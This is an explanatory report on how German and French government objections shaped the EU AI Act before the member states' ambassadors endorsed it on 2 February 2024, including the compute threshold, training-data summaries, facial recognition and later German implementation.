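# German and French resistance to the EU AI Act and the ambassadors' vote of 2 February 2024

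## Background: the December deal and how the Council votes

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states' governments reached a provisional agreement on it on 8 December 2023, but for much of January 2024 it was unclear whether enough governments would still support it. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing of the liberal Free Democratic Party (FDP), withheld his consent until 30 January. The French government wanted changes to the rules for the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, and Bertuzzi (2024) reported for the news site Euractiv that French officials had tried to delay the ambassadors' vote and gather a coalition against the deal. The ambassadors of the 27 member states endorsed the text unanimously on 2 February.

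### A law organised by use

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 as a form of product regulation. A company's duties depend on what its AI system is for and how much harm that use could cause. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Compromise reached on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists four classes of system: prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk and minimal-risk. The prohibited class includes systems that score citizens on their social behaviour or read employees' emotions at work. Software that helps a bank judge a loan applicant is high-risk, so its maker must test and document it before sale. For limited-risk systems, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Minimal-risk systems carry almost no new duties.

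Remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, such as by their faces on camera, falls into two of these classes. The Act bans police from using it live in public places, with listed exceptions, and treats searching recordings afterwards as high-risk. The German government had wanted a ban on live use without exceptions but found no majority for it among the other governments. Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the German Justice Ministry told the German parliament's digital committee this five days after the deal, according to the session's verbatim record, the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 54. Sitzung* (2023).

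Classifying AI by its use works badly for models that have no particular use. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and six days later the Council, where the national governments sit, adopted its negotiating position. Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023. By then its members had seen the public use the same model for school essays, program code and legal questions. They gave the developers of such models separate duties that applied however customers used the product. Parliament used the term "foundation model", defined as a model "trained on broad data at scale" and adaptable to many tasks. The final Act uses "general-purpose AI model" instead.

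Jascha Bareis's Verfassungsblog essay *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) argues for regulating foundation models themselves. A security gap or bias in one model can spread to every application built on it. If the law covers only the applications, the cost of compliance falls on small firms and public agencies that adapt a model they did not make.

### The joint paper of November 2023

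Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the final wording of EU laws in closed negotiations called trilogues. Four rounds between June and October 2023 settled the easier parts of the AI Act. The Spanish government, which then held the Council's rotating presidency and negotiated for all 27 member states, was working towards a tiered scheme for foundation models. According to *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* in Tech Policy Press, every provider would document its model's performance and limits and show that it complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also register them in an EU database, assess their systemic risks and face audits. The dispute at that stage was over who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to do so within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted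 the criteria in the Act itself.

France, Germany and Italy then turned against the scheme as a whole. On 30 October their economy ministers, Bruno Le Maire, Robert Habeck and Adolfo Urso, met in Rome with industry representatives. Their joint press release, which the Italian Embassy in Paris published in *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull'intelligenza artificiale*, is mainly about closer cooperation on AI, with shorter passages on venture capital, red tape and raw materials. In it, Habeck called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI", with rules where specific risks arise in application. Habeck was a Green, so the FDP was never alone in Germany in wanting lighter rules on models, although the minister who held out in January was from the FDP. When the Bundestag committee later asked who had written the joint paper, his state secretary,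 Franziska Brantner, traced it to the Rome meeting. Meyer-Cabri added that it was the whole German government's paper, not any single ministry's.

The talks broke down before that paper was in circulation. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) reports that on 9 November participants in a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party opposed any plan to regulate foundation models. The next day Parliament's negotiators walked out of a technical meeting because, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), the Spanish presidency had no clear mandate to negotiate. Kai Zenner, adviser to the German member of Parliament Axel Voss, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that as he left the room he would have given the Act a "maybe 0% or 10%" chance, though a few days later he was back to even odds.

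Italy, France and Germany circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) on 18 November, as the Brussels news agency Agence Europe reported in *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Their premise was that the risks of AI lie in its application "rather than in the technology itself". They therefore accepted rules for general-purpose AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, but proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the foundation models underneath.

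The three governments proposed fairly light obligations. Developers would only have to write a model card for each foundation model and make it available. The governments suggested that this data sheet might give the number of parameters, the intended use, the known limitations, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. An AI governance body could draw up guidelines and check the cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer's breaches to that body, which should make suspected violations public. There would be no sanctions at first. The EU could create a system of penalties only if developers repeatedly failed to correct reported breaches during an observation period of unspecified length, and only after a further impact assessment. The three governments also said they were "opposed to a two-tier approach for foundation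 models".

In an essay on Verfassungsblog, Bareis dismissed the joint paper's proposals as lofty principles with no external check and no sanctions. He overstated the case, because the governments did leave open the possibility of a supervising body and later penalties. But for the first years, a developer with a poor model card would have risked little beyond bad publicity. Bareis fairly asks how a rule can be mandatory without enforcement, and the joint paper has no real answer beyond the prospect of later sanctions.

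*Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report carried by Inquirer Technology, predicted that the paper would speed up the negotiations, but in the short run it did not. A technical meeting on 27 November ended without progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Parliament's side was by then willing to accept a code of conduct if it came with some basic obligations and if models with systemic risks faced binding rules on matters such as cybersecurity and testing. The Spanish presidency replied that it would not go beyond codes of conduct. The ambassadors revised the presidency's mandate on 29 November and 1 December, and the last trilogue opened on 6 December.

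### The two tiers of the December deal

The trilogue ended on 8 December after about 37 hours of negotiation. It produced a two-tier scheme of the kind the joint paper had opposed. The fullest official summary is the Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), a note from the presidency to the ambassadors.

Every provider of a general-purpose model has basic transparency duties. It must keep technical documentation up to date and give it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, a new body inside the Commission. It must give companies that build on its model the information they need for their own compliance. It must also have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used to train the model.

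Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it adequately against cyberattack and report serious incidents to the authorities. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. This threshold was a compromise. The Council's mandate had been 10^26, ten times as much computation, and Parliament had at first wanted a figure below 10^25.

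Computing power is a rough measure of what a model can do. Parsa Marvi, a Social Democrat on the Bundestag committee, pointed out that developers were moving towards smaller models and said the law could have classified models by use instead. Brantner answered that the threshold was not the only route into the stricter tier. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below it, and the presidency's note lists the grounds as the number of parameters, the quality and size of the dataset, the kinds of input and output, and the reach among business users. The Commission's questions and answers on the Act also mention evaluations of a model's capabilities and its access to tools. The deal obliges the Commission to adjust the threshold as hardware and algorithms improve.

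When asked which models then exceeded 10^25, Brantner said she had heard that "ChatGPT 4" (OpenAI's GPT-4) and Google's Gemini would fall under the rule. She did not name any European models, including those of Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral AI, the start-ups that the three governments hoped to protect.

That afternoon Reinhard Brandl, a Christian Democrat, told Brantner that most of the joint paper had not made it into the December deal; she replied that it had made a very noticeable difference. Brandl was right about structure, since the deal has two tiers, as well as statutory duties and fines. Brantner could point to the codes of practice, which industry will draw up with the member states taking part and the AI Office coordinating. Providers can follow a code to show that they meet their legal duties, whereas the joint paper would have had codes replace those duties. If a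 code proves inadequate, the EU can impose common rules instead. Providers also face no fines during the first year in which the rules apply, and they get two extra years for models already on the market when the rules take effect.

### A text that arrived in January

On 13 December neither Brantner nor Meyer-Cabri had a full text, and they told the committee repeatedly that they were judging a complex law from fragments, some of them oral. Drafting teams spent part of January aligning the recitals, the law's explanatory preamble, with the articles. According to *Unofficial Final Text of EU AI Act Released* (2024), by the law firm Sidley, governments reportedly received the text on 21 January, it leaked on 22 January, the telecommunications working party discussed it on 24 January, and the Belgian presidency, which had succeeded the Spanish one at New Year, sent out the official version on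 26 January.

According to IAPP's *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online*, the leaked document ran to 892 pages in four columns because it set the final wording beside the three institutions' earlier positions. The KI Bundesverband (2024), an association of about 450 German AI companies, welcomed the leak as the end of weeks of uncertainty about what the negotiators had agreed. Bertuzzi reported that most governments kept their reservations at the working party's meeting because they had not had time to analyse the text. The ambassadors voted twelve days after the text was first circulated.

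### Coreper and the arithmetic of blocking

The ambassadors meet as the Committee of Permanent Representatives, known as Coreper. Ministers formally adopt EU laws, but Coreper settles the Council's position beforehand. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 1 December 2009 adopting the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2009), a matter that needs no further discussion goes onto the ministers' agenda as an "A item", which they can approve without debate. A minister may still ask for the item's withdrawal, so a deal can legally be challenged after it has passed Coreper. Deals are rarely at risk by then, which is why the struggle over the AI Act centred on a meeting of ambassadors.

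In its note, the presidency asked the ambassadors to endorse the text on 2 February and to let the presidency inform Parliament that the Council would approve the law if Parliament adopted it in exactly that form, apart from legal and linguistic revision. The second request left little room for a government that liked most of the deal but wanted to change one article.

The Council needs a qualified majority to pass a law of this kind. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority* page, at least 55% of member states (15 of 27) must vote in favour, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. Any 13 member states can block a law by not voting for it. A smaller group can block it only if it includes at least four member states and represents more than 35% of the population. The four-state minimum stops the three largest countries from vetoing laws by themselves.

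Both percentages are shares of the whole Union, not of the votes cast, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Germany's divided coalition could therefore help to block the Act simply by failing to agree on an instruction to its ambassador.

The governments of France, Germany, Italy and Austria had reservations in January, according to IAPP. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2023/2827* (2023) gives the population shares for 2024.

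| Governments not voting yes | Population shares (%) | Total (%) | Enough to block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy, Austria | 18.72 + 15.11 + 13.25 + 2.02 | 49.10 | Yes |
| Germany, France, Italy | 18.72 + 15.11 + 13.25 | 47.08 | No, only three states |
| France, Italy, Austria | 15.11 + 13.25 + 2.02 | 30.38 | No, three states and under 35% |

Austria has only 2% of the EU's population, but as the fourth state it would have turned the other three's 47% into a blocking minority. Germany was harder to replace. Without it, the other three needed at least one more government and more than another 4.62% of the population to exceed 35%. Romania, the sixth-largest member state, would have brought them only to 34.61%. Of the remaining countries, only Spain and Poland were each big enough to make up the difference. Spain's government had negotiated the deal, and Poland's was not among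 the four on IAPP's list. Two or more smaller states could have done it together, but the French government would have had to find them within days. Sidley, writing on 1 February, two days after the German decision, cited EU officials who saw "no chance" that the text would fail.

The governments were also short of time. Voters were to elect a new European Parliament in June 2024, and Meyer-Cabri told the Bundestag committee that the outgoing one would hold its last plenary session in April. If Parliament did not adopt the Act by then, it would pass to the next legislature. Parliament's committees planned to vote on 13 February and the full Parliament on 10 or 11 April, and in between lawyers and linguists had to check several hundred pages. A government that insisted on changes would have had to reopen the talks with Parliament in the ten weeks between the ambassadors' vote and the plenary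 vote, or the law would be delayed until after the election.

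## The FDP's objections and Germany's decision to agree

Germany's lead ministries for the AI Act were Robert Habeck's Economy Ministry and Marco Buschmann's Justice Ministry. Volker Wissing, the digital minister and, like Buschmann, a member of the FDP, was not in charge of it. But the German ambassador could vote yes only if the whole government agreed, so Wissing could hold up Germany's vote by withholding his consent.

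The party's objections came from two politicians with different concerns. Wissing thought the December deal put too many duties on companies that develop AI. Svenja Hahn, who had followed the negotiations for the liberal group in the European Parliament, thought it gave the police too much freedom to use facial recognition.

### Wissing's fear of over-regulation

On 13 December 2023, Wissing told the Bundestag's digital committee that he wanted a European law on AI but did not want Europe to become the most strictly regulated market. He said the law should regulate what people do with AI and, as far as possible, not the technology itself, because nobody could foresee the effects of regulating the technology. AI was developing so fast, he argued, that such rules might soon be outdated, and developers would then move elsewhere.

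He preferred the code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 countries had agreed that autumn, and he told the committee that he had personally proposed it. He argued that a common code would put companies in Europe, America and Japan on an equal footing. He also thought it suited the safety risks of AI, which he believed governments could control only globally. The second argument is better, because an EU law can keep a dangerous model off the European market but cannot stop a company from building it somewhere else.

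The G7 code is voluntary, however, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. Wissing told the committee that the code was also meant to help prepare the negotiations on the Act, so he did not present it purely as an alternative. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, later argued that the final Act made too little use of mandatory self-regulation and so missed the chance to connect with the G7 code.

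Wissing also worried about double regulation. EU product law already requires a manufacturer that builds AI into a machine to show that the machine is safe. If the AI Act applies as well, the manufacturer may have to assess and document the same hazard twice, and the added cost is harder for a firm with fifty employees to absorb than for Siemens.

But fewer duties for model developers would have meant more risk for some of the small firms that build on their models. Franziska Brantner, Habeck's state secretary, pointed out to the committee that a small company selling a high-risk product may be liable for it. If the company has built the product on another developer's model, it needs information about that model, and the Act obliges the developer to supply it.

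### Hahn's objection to the written text

The negotiators announced their deal on 8 December, and the Council's staff wrote up the full legal text afterwards. According to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*, Hahn found that the version of 22 December let the police use facial recognition on recordings without a court's approval, which she said the negotiators had not agreed to. On 12 January Table.Media quoted her as calling it "unspeakable" that the Spanish presidency had let the text depart from the deal on crucial points.

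There is a good civil-liberties case for her position. The Act's strictest limits apply to live facial recognition, but a search of recordings can reveal just as much. If a station keeps its footage for a month, the police can work out afterwards who travelled to a demonstration and with whom, even if they did not know in advance whom to look for. The main protection against misuse is that someone outside the police has to approve the search. Maximilian Mordhorst, an FDP member of the Bundestag committee, added that this should be settled at EU level because Germans travel freely within the Union and would be exposed to whatever their neighbours' police were allowed to do.

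The committee's record partly supports Hahn's account of the negotiations. Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the Justice Ministry told the members on 13 December that, as far as his ministry had heard, searches of recordings would also need a judge's approval. He called this an important barrier against loopholes. But he also said that the wording on remote biometric identification referred to "other authorities" as well as judges, which he attributed to the legal systems of other member states. So at least part of what Hahn objected to may have been in the drafts before 22 December.

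The Act as adopted is less strict than Meyer-Cabri had described. Under Article 26(10), police who search recordings for a suspect or a convicted person need authorisation from a court or from an administrative authority whose decision a court can review. They can request it up to 48 hours after they start, and they need none for the first identification of a possible suspect if they rely on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. Hahn was therefore right that police can search recordings without a judge's approval. Her comparison with China went too far, because the Act forbids untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, the threat of a crime or the search for a missing person.

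### What the lead ministries thought in December

In the German dispute, the Justice Ministry, though led by the FDP, was not simply opposed to the other parties' ministries. Meyer-Cabri and Brantner appeared before the committee together, and each thanked the other's ministry for its cooperation. Brantner remarked that people always said the coalition partners only quarrelled, but that on this subject they had worked together very well.

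Brantner said that on both biometrics and foundation models the outcome was very close to what Germany had asked for, and that the government had feared worse in the preceding weeks. She was pleased that the Act left out research and development. Meyer-Cabri said that the limits on live facial recognition came close to the strict ban Germany had wanted. He said it would be allowed only for serious crimes, with a judge's approval, to search for one specific person, and with a test of proportionality at almost every step. Both officials made their approval conditional on the full text, which matters for Hahn's complaint because Meyer-Cabri had welcomed the requirement for a judge's approval for searches of recordings.

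Thomas Jarzombek, a Christian Democrat in the opposition, called the deal the "worst of both worlds", saying it allowed biometric surveillance and burdened foundation models with bureaucracy. This in effect combined Hahn's objection with Wissing's.

Barbara Benkstein of the far-right AfD then tried to set the ministries against Wissing. She reminded them that he had said before the last trilogue that it would be less dramatic if the Act failed than if they got it wrong. Brantner replied that Wissing was absolutely right and that a government should keep negotiating rather than accept a bad result. Meyer-Cabri said that Wissing had been speaking for the whole government. The three ministries were not publicly disagreeing with each other at this point.

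Wissing arrived after this discussion, and Reinhard Brandl, another Christian Democrat, told him that his ministry had played no part in it. Brandl liked what Wissing had been saying about the AI Act in the press, but he had no impression that any of it had reached the negotiations, and neither of the officials who had just spoken had mentioned it. Wissing called this a particularly unsuitable example. He said that he and his ministry had played an important role, and cited his work in the G7 and the G20 and a meeting of EU telecommunications ministers the week before.

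Brandl's criticism was too sweeping. The whole government had approved the joint paper with France and Italy, so Wissing's ministry must have had a say in it. But Wissing's best evidence concerned international forums, where nobody was negotiating the text of the Act. He also assured Brandl that the ministries always reached common positions very quickly, yet less than seven weeks later the Chancellery had to step in because they could not reach one.

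### The case for agreeing

The Social Democrats (SPD) and the Greens supported the deal despite its compromises. Tabea Rößner, the Green who chaired the committee, welcomed it mainly because it gave companies legal certainty. Marvi and Zorn (2024) made the SPD's case in *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act* on the day of the ambassadors' vote. They argued that the Act would protect people from discrimination, manipulation and widespread surveillance, and help companies through legal certainty and room for experiments. They admitted that their group had wanted broader bans on biometric surveillance, but thought it would be disastrous to throw away years of negotiation. They also pointed out that each member state could still adopt stricter rules, and said they wanted to use these options.

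Support from business was more telling, since Wissing claimed to be acting in its interest. The KI Bundesverband, which represents German AI companies, complained on 23 January that parts of the text regulated the technology wholesale instead of its uses, which was Wissing's own argument. Three days later, with Germany's vote in doubt, the association nevertheless warned against rejecting the Act. The KI Bundesverband (2024) still had objections, especially to the Act's definition of AI, but said that the European elections and the formation of a new Commission would delay any replacement, and that ordinary companies might spend months not knowing which rules would apply to their AI products. It asked whether a political signal justified this delay and uncertainty.

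It also responded to Hahn's side, arguing that surveillance of public places was mainly a question of security policy, which the bodies responsible for security should settle separately. A separate debate would have suited AI companies, but it does not really meet her objection, because the Act was about to set the EU's minimum standard for police searches and the debate would have started from that standard.

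Bitkom changed its tone too. The day after the trilogue, Bitkom (2023) had called the deal a political show at the expense of business and society and said its rules on generative AI went too far. By 30 January, Bitkom (2024) was pleased that the stand-off seemed to be over, and its president, Ralf Wintergerst, expected more legal certainty if the authorities applied the Act sensibly. So neither association was asking Wissing to hold out by then.

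### The settlement of 30 January

Table.Media's *AI Act could fail in the Council* (2024) reported on 29 January that the office of the Social Democratic chancellor, Olaf Scholz, had intervened. The SPD and the Greens supported the trilogue compromise, but the FDP resisted it, especially Wissing's ministry. Wissing gave way the next day. The lead ministries announced that Germany would vote yes, according to Table.Media.

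Wissing presented this as a success. *Germany to approve EU's planned AI act*, a Reuters report by Ersen, Rinke and Chambers (2024), quoted him as saying that the wrangling had ended in "an acceptable compromise". He said that he had achieved improvements for small and medium-sized businesses that would spare them disproportionate requirements but, according to Reuters, he "gave no further details". Mangin's report for Agence Europe, *Germany announces support for agreement on AI Act*, repeated the claim, also without saying what the improvements were.

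They can hardly have been changes to the Act, because the Belgian presidency was asking governments to endorse the text as it stood. Wissing may have meant gains from earlier rounds of negotiation. The lead ministries welcomed the vote on 2 February in a statement by BMWK (2024), the Economy Ministry. The only specific benefit they named for small firms and start-ups was the rules on regulatory sandboxes, supervised schemes in which companies can test new products with more freedom than usual. Germany had proposed them, but Brantner had already listed them as a German success on 13 December, so they cannot have been what secured Wissing's consent in January.

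He did get one new thing, or at least he announced it as government policy. Bloomberg's *Germany to Back EU AI Act as Digital Ministry Drops Opposition* (2024) quotes his promise that, when implementing the Act, "we will use the maximum scope to avoid double regulation". Germany could make that promise without EU approval, and it required little compromise because Habeck also wanted lean implementation, as he said in the statement of 2 February.

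The press mostly treated the outcome as a defeat for Wissing. Table.Media wrote that his criticism had not prevailed. Bertuzzi (2024) reported for Euractiv that Wissing was isolated among his coalition partners and had to drop his reservations. This reading is more convincing than Wissing's own, because none of the sources mentions a change to the Act that he obtained in January.

Wissing later said much the same in an interview with the German Press Agency, which Aussiedlerbote's *Wissing* reproduces. Speaking after the Act took effect in August 2024, he said that some provisions still went too far and that he would have liked a law that was friendlier to innovation, but that "a compromise is better than no regulation at all". Before the trilogue, he had played down the danger of having no Act. For the future, he wanted simple rules enforced by existing authorities.

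### Double regulation after 2024

The EU has since dealt with part of Wissing's complaint. AI that performs a safety function in a product can count as high-risk if the product falls under one of the EU laws listed in the AI Act's first annex. The manufacturer must then comply with both that law and the AI Act. Machinery was originally on the list, but the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, took it largely out of the AI Act to avoid this overlap. AI in machines now mainly falls under the EU's Machinery Regulation.

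The final amendment also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. In its proposal for the amendment, the Commission had warned that delays in preparing the high-risk rules could raise costs considerably and slow innovation. It proposed tying the start of those rules to the availability of technical standards and extending the Act's concessions for small and medium-sized firms to somewhat larger ones.

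This partly vindicates Wissing, though only on the overlap with product law. The machinery change does not affect the duties for general-purpose models, which had troubled him more in December 2023. It also came two and a half years after he consented, by which time the FDP had no seats left in the Bundestag.

The Act gave member states until August 2025 to name their supervisory authorities, but the Bundestag passed Germany's implementing law only on 11 June 2026 (*Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). Bitkom welcomed the law in *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026) because companies would finally know which authority was responsible for what.

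Germany's implementing law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), is close in structure to what Wissing had asked for. It creates no large new authority. The Bundesnetzagentur, which already regulated telecommunications and energy networks, supervises most AI systems. The financial regulator BaFin supervises those in banking and insurance, and product safety authorities remain responsible for the products they already check. In line with the change for machinery, the law leaves AI in machines to the authorities that enforce the Machinery Regulation, and a new centre at the Bundesnetzagentur can provide them with expertise in difficult cases.

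However, companies do not get a single office for everything. The sixteen federal states supervise their own public bodies, and state law determines who supervises AI in the media. In January 2024 the KI Bundesverband had asked for uniform enforcement across Europe and warned Germany against stricter rules of its own. The new centre is meant to ensure that German authorities at least answer the same legal question in the same way. In a resolution accompanying the law, the Bundestag described a one-stop shop as a goal still to pursue.

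### Facial recognition in German law

German policy on facial recognition has moved away from what Hahn wanted. In 2023 Meyer-Cabri told the committee that no member state had to introduce live facial recognition and that each could set stricter limits than the Act. Members asked three times whether Germany would do so, and the officials answered that it was too early to say. In 2026 a coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats decided to let the Federal Police, who are responsible for borders and railway stations, use the technology.

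The change is part of a reform of the Federal Police Act. The Bundestag first voted for it in July (taz, *Bundestag beschließt Live-Gesichtserkennung*, 2026). After a mishap with that vote, members voted again on 25 September and reached the necessary majority, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026). The Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, also consented (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026). The final Bundestag vote was on the version that the interior committee had amended (Hausding, *Schlussabstimmung über die Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*, 2026).

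The committee had added the new power, § 31b, which is set out in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026). Police may compare live camera images with a file of wanted faces, but only the following people may be in that file:

- people who pose an urgent danger to someone's life or to the security of the state;
- people whom specific facts suggest will soon commit a terrorist offence;
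- victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- missing people whose life or health is in serious danger.

A court must order each operation, for at most 72 hours at a time. In an emergency, senior police officials can order one themselves, but the order lapses if a court does not confirm it within 24 hours. Two trained officers check every match separately, unless there is no time for the second check. The system may use only live images and has no access to stored recordings.

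These are real safeguards, and requiring a court order is stricter than the AI Act, which also allows approval by an independent administrative authority. The Justice Ministry's insistence on judges has survived. But in 2023 the German government wanted no live facial recognition in public places at all. The SPD's position has changed most. In February 2024 its spokesmen promised to use Germany's freedom to protect people better against remote biometric identification, and in July 2026 its committee members voted for § 31b together with the Christian Democrats. The Greens and the Left Party voted against, and the AfD abstained.

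The implementing law adds some supervision. An independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur, made up of the agency's president and vice-presidents, oversees high-risk AI in policing, border control and the courts. The Federal Police must report to it every application to use live facial recognition and the court's decision. But the chamber may not review whether a particular order or search was lawful, including the searches of recordings that Hahn had objected to.

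Parliament is considering further powers to search for faces after the event. The government bill in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* would let investigators automatically compare biometric data with publicly accessible material on the internet. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that campaigns on automated decision-making, notes that investigators could use this to identify or find witnesses as well as suspects. It lists similar provisions for the Federal Criminal Police and the Federal Police, and one that lets the migration office check the identity of foreigners without a valid passport. At the interior committee's hearing on 21 September 2026, experts' opinions on three government bills on digital investigations ranged from approval to complete rejection, according to the Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse*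 (2026).

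## France's objections and the vote of 2 February

After the German government's decision of 30 January, France was the last country withholding its support. Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) reports that the French government's two remaining objections were that the threshold for models with systemic risk was too low and that the duty to publish a summary of training data was too broad.

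### The threshold and the training-data summary

Both objections came from the fear that the law would hold back European developers as they tried to catch up with American ones. In *EU countries reach agreement on AI*, a report for the Italian news agency ANSA, Briganti (2024) describes keeping Europe in the AI race as France's imperative.

The December deal had set the threshold at 10^25 operations, not at the Council's 10^26. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that training took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. A European start-up that trained a model on the scale of GPT-4 would therefore have fallen into the stricter tier. With a threshold of 10^26, it could have used much more computation than GPT-4 required before reaching that tier.

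The same figures are also the best argument against France, because a threshold of 10^26 would have left out both GPT-4 and Gemini. Parliament had opposed the joint paper on similar grounds. Bertuzzi explains that MEPs found it unacceptable to exempt the most powerful models and leave the whole burden of regulation on smaller companies.

The training-data summary must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow a template from the AI Office. It is meant to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest enforce their rights. According to the recital that explains the duty, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and take account of trade secrets. A developer could list the main datasets and describe the other sources in a short narrative.

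The French government still thought a public summary would reveal too much. Communia's *AI Act: transparency is no threat to business secrets* (2024) summarises a *Le Monde* report in which a government source worried about developers' "recettes de fabrication" (manufacturing recipes). France wanted a third party to collect requests from rights holders and pass them to the technology companies, so that no summary would have to be public.

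Communia, an association that campaigns for the public domain, answered that the deal required a list of ingredients, not the recipe. Coca-Cola prints its ingredients on every bottle but keeps its formula secret. Communia added that anyone who publishes on the internet is a rights holder, so no intermediary could handle all the requests. It also said that researchers and the public would learn nothing under the French plan.

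The practical argument is better than the analogy. Choosing and mixing data is a large part of a model developer's skill, so a complete list of training data might well help a competitor. But the recital covered only the main data collections, so the French government was objecting to a stricter duty than the one in the text.

### Disagreement in Paris

France's position was mainly the Economy Ministry's. Bertuzzi reports that the Culture Ministry opposed it because it wanted to protect rights holders, and that the Interior Ministry opposed it because it was satisfied with the exceptions for the police. France had worked for those exceptions. Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* calls France a driving force behind an exception that lets police use biometric systems to infer people's race, religion or political opinions. If the talks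 had reopened, Parliament could have asked for changes to the police exceptions too, so the Economy Ministry's campaign put them at risk.

The Culture Ministry was less outspoken in public. Electron Libre's *France continues its offensive against copyright protection* complains that the culture minister, Rima Abdul-Malak, avoided telling an audience of authors in her last speech on the subject that she did not support the transparency duty. This fits poorly with Bertuzzi's account, although a minister may follow the government's line in public while her officials argue against it internally.

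Her successor, Rachida Dati, also took a middle position. In the week after the vote, she told the National Assembly that the government had paid attention to the balance between creators' rights and trade secrets (*IA Act*, 2024). She was answering a question from Isabelle Rauch, a member of the governing majority.

### From the technical meeting to the vote

Mangin reports in *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions before voting* that national delegations at the technical meeting of 24 January asked about open-source models, exemptions and when the rules would start. Several complained that inconsistent definitions could cause legal uncertainty. The French and German governments reportedly wanted to discuss general-purpose AI again, and some governments wanted a smaller mandate for the AI Office, which the Commission had decided that day to set up.

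A French official told Politico that France was seeking to reopen the trilogue, according to Pinsent Masons. The Belgian presidency refused. Negotiators had already closed the articles, so in January governments could try to influence only the recitals, and the presidency resisted large changes even there. Bertuzzi describes its approach as "take-it-or-leave-it". The presidency also kept to the date of 2 February, partly to give the lawyers time to revise the text and to limit last-minute lobbying.

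The French attempt to delay the vote therefore failed. France also needed allies to win concessions or defeat the deal, but the four governments with reservations wanted different things. France wanted lighter duties for model developers, while Austria wanted tighter limits on biometric surveillance. The four governments could have blocked the Act together without sharing a reason. Agreeing on amendments would have been much harder, because any change that pleased Austria would have upset the French Interior Ministry.

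Once Germany backed the deal, a blocking minority became very unlikely. The Italian government was also unhappy with the deal but decided not to oppose it. Bertuzzi's explanation is that Italy had no leading AI start-up to defend and held the presidency of the G7, where AI was an important subject. It would have been awkward for Italy to lead international talks on AI after helping to defeat the EU's own law.

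On Friday 2 February, all 27 ambassadors endorsed the text. An EU diplomatic source said France was backing it "subject to strict conditions", according to a report that day in the trade publication Insurance Journal (2024).

### What France obtained

France wanted the Act's implementation to leave room for competitive European models, protect business secrets and spare companies excessive paperwork for high-risk systems. It also wanted the Commission to reassess the threshold and the other criteria for systemic risk. These requests were political, and France's consent did not legally depend on them. The Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2024) lists statements by Austria, Slovakia and the Commission, but none by France.

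The French and German requests went into the Commission's statement instead. In the European Commission's *Statement of the Commission on the AI Act implementation work* (2024), it made three main promises:

- It would set up an expert group from the member states' authorities, to advise on guidance and help avoid duplicate procedures under EU product laws.
- The AI Office's template for the training-data summary would balance trade secrets against the rights of copyright holders.
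- When updating the parameters for general-purpose models, the Commission would take into account how fast their performance was changing.

The expert group mattered most to Germany. According to IAPP, a spokesman for Volker Wissing told Politico that Germany had asked the Commission to clarify that the Act did not apply to AI in medical devices. The Commission instead promised advice on how the Act would work alongside the Medical Device Regulation and the machinery rules. This partly answered Wissing's concern about double regulation but left the Act unchanged. According to minutes of the ambassadors' meeting seen by Kroet (2024, *Commission sets up expert group for AI trade secrets, copyright questions*), the German representative supported the group and the French one asked for more clarity about trade secrets.

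The French Economy Ministry presented the outcome as a success, saying that France had changed its position "because we have been heard". Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* names two gains: regular updates of the threshold and a mention of business secrecy in a recital. But the presidency's note to the ambassadors on 26 January, a week before the vote, already described both. The French government may have obtained the wording on trade secrets earlier in the month, while negotiators were still drafting the recitals. In the final week, it gained little beyond the Commission's assurances.

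France also announced that it would like to host the AI Office, and its Economy Ministry said it intended to be closely involved in the office's work wherever the office was located.

### The Austrian and Slovak statements

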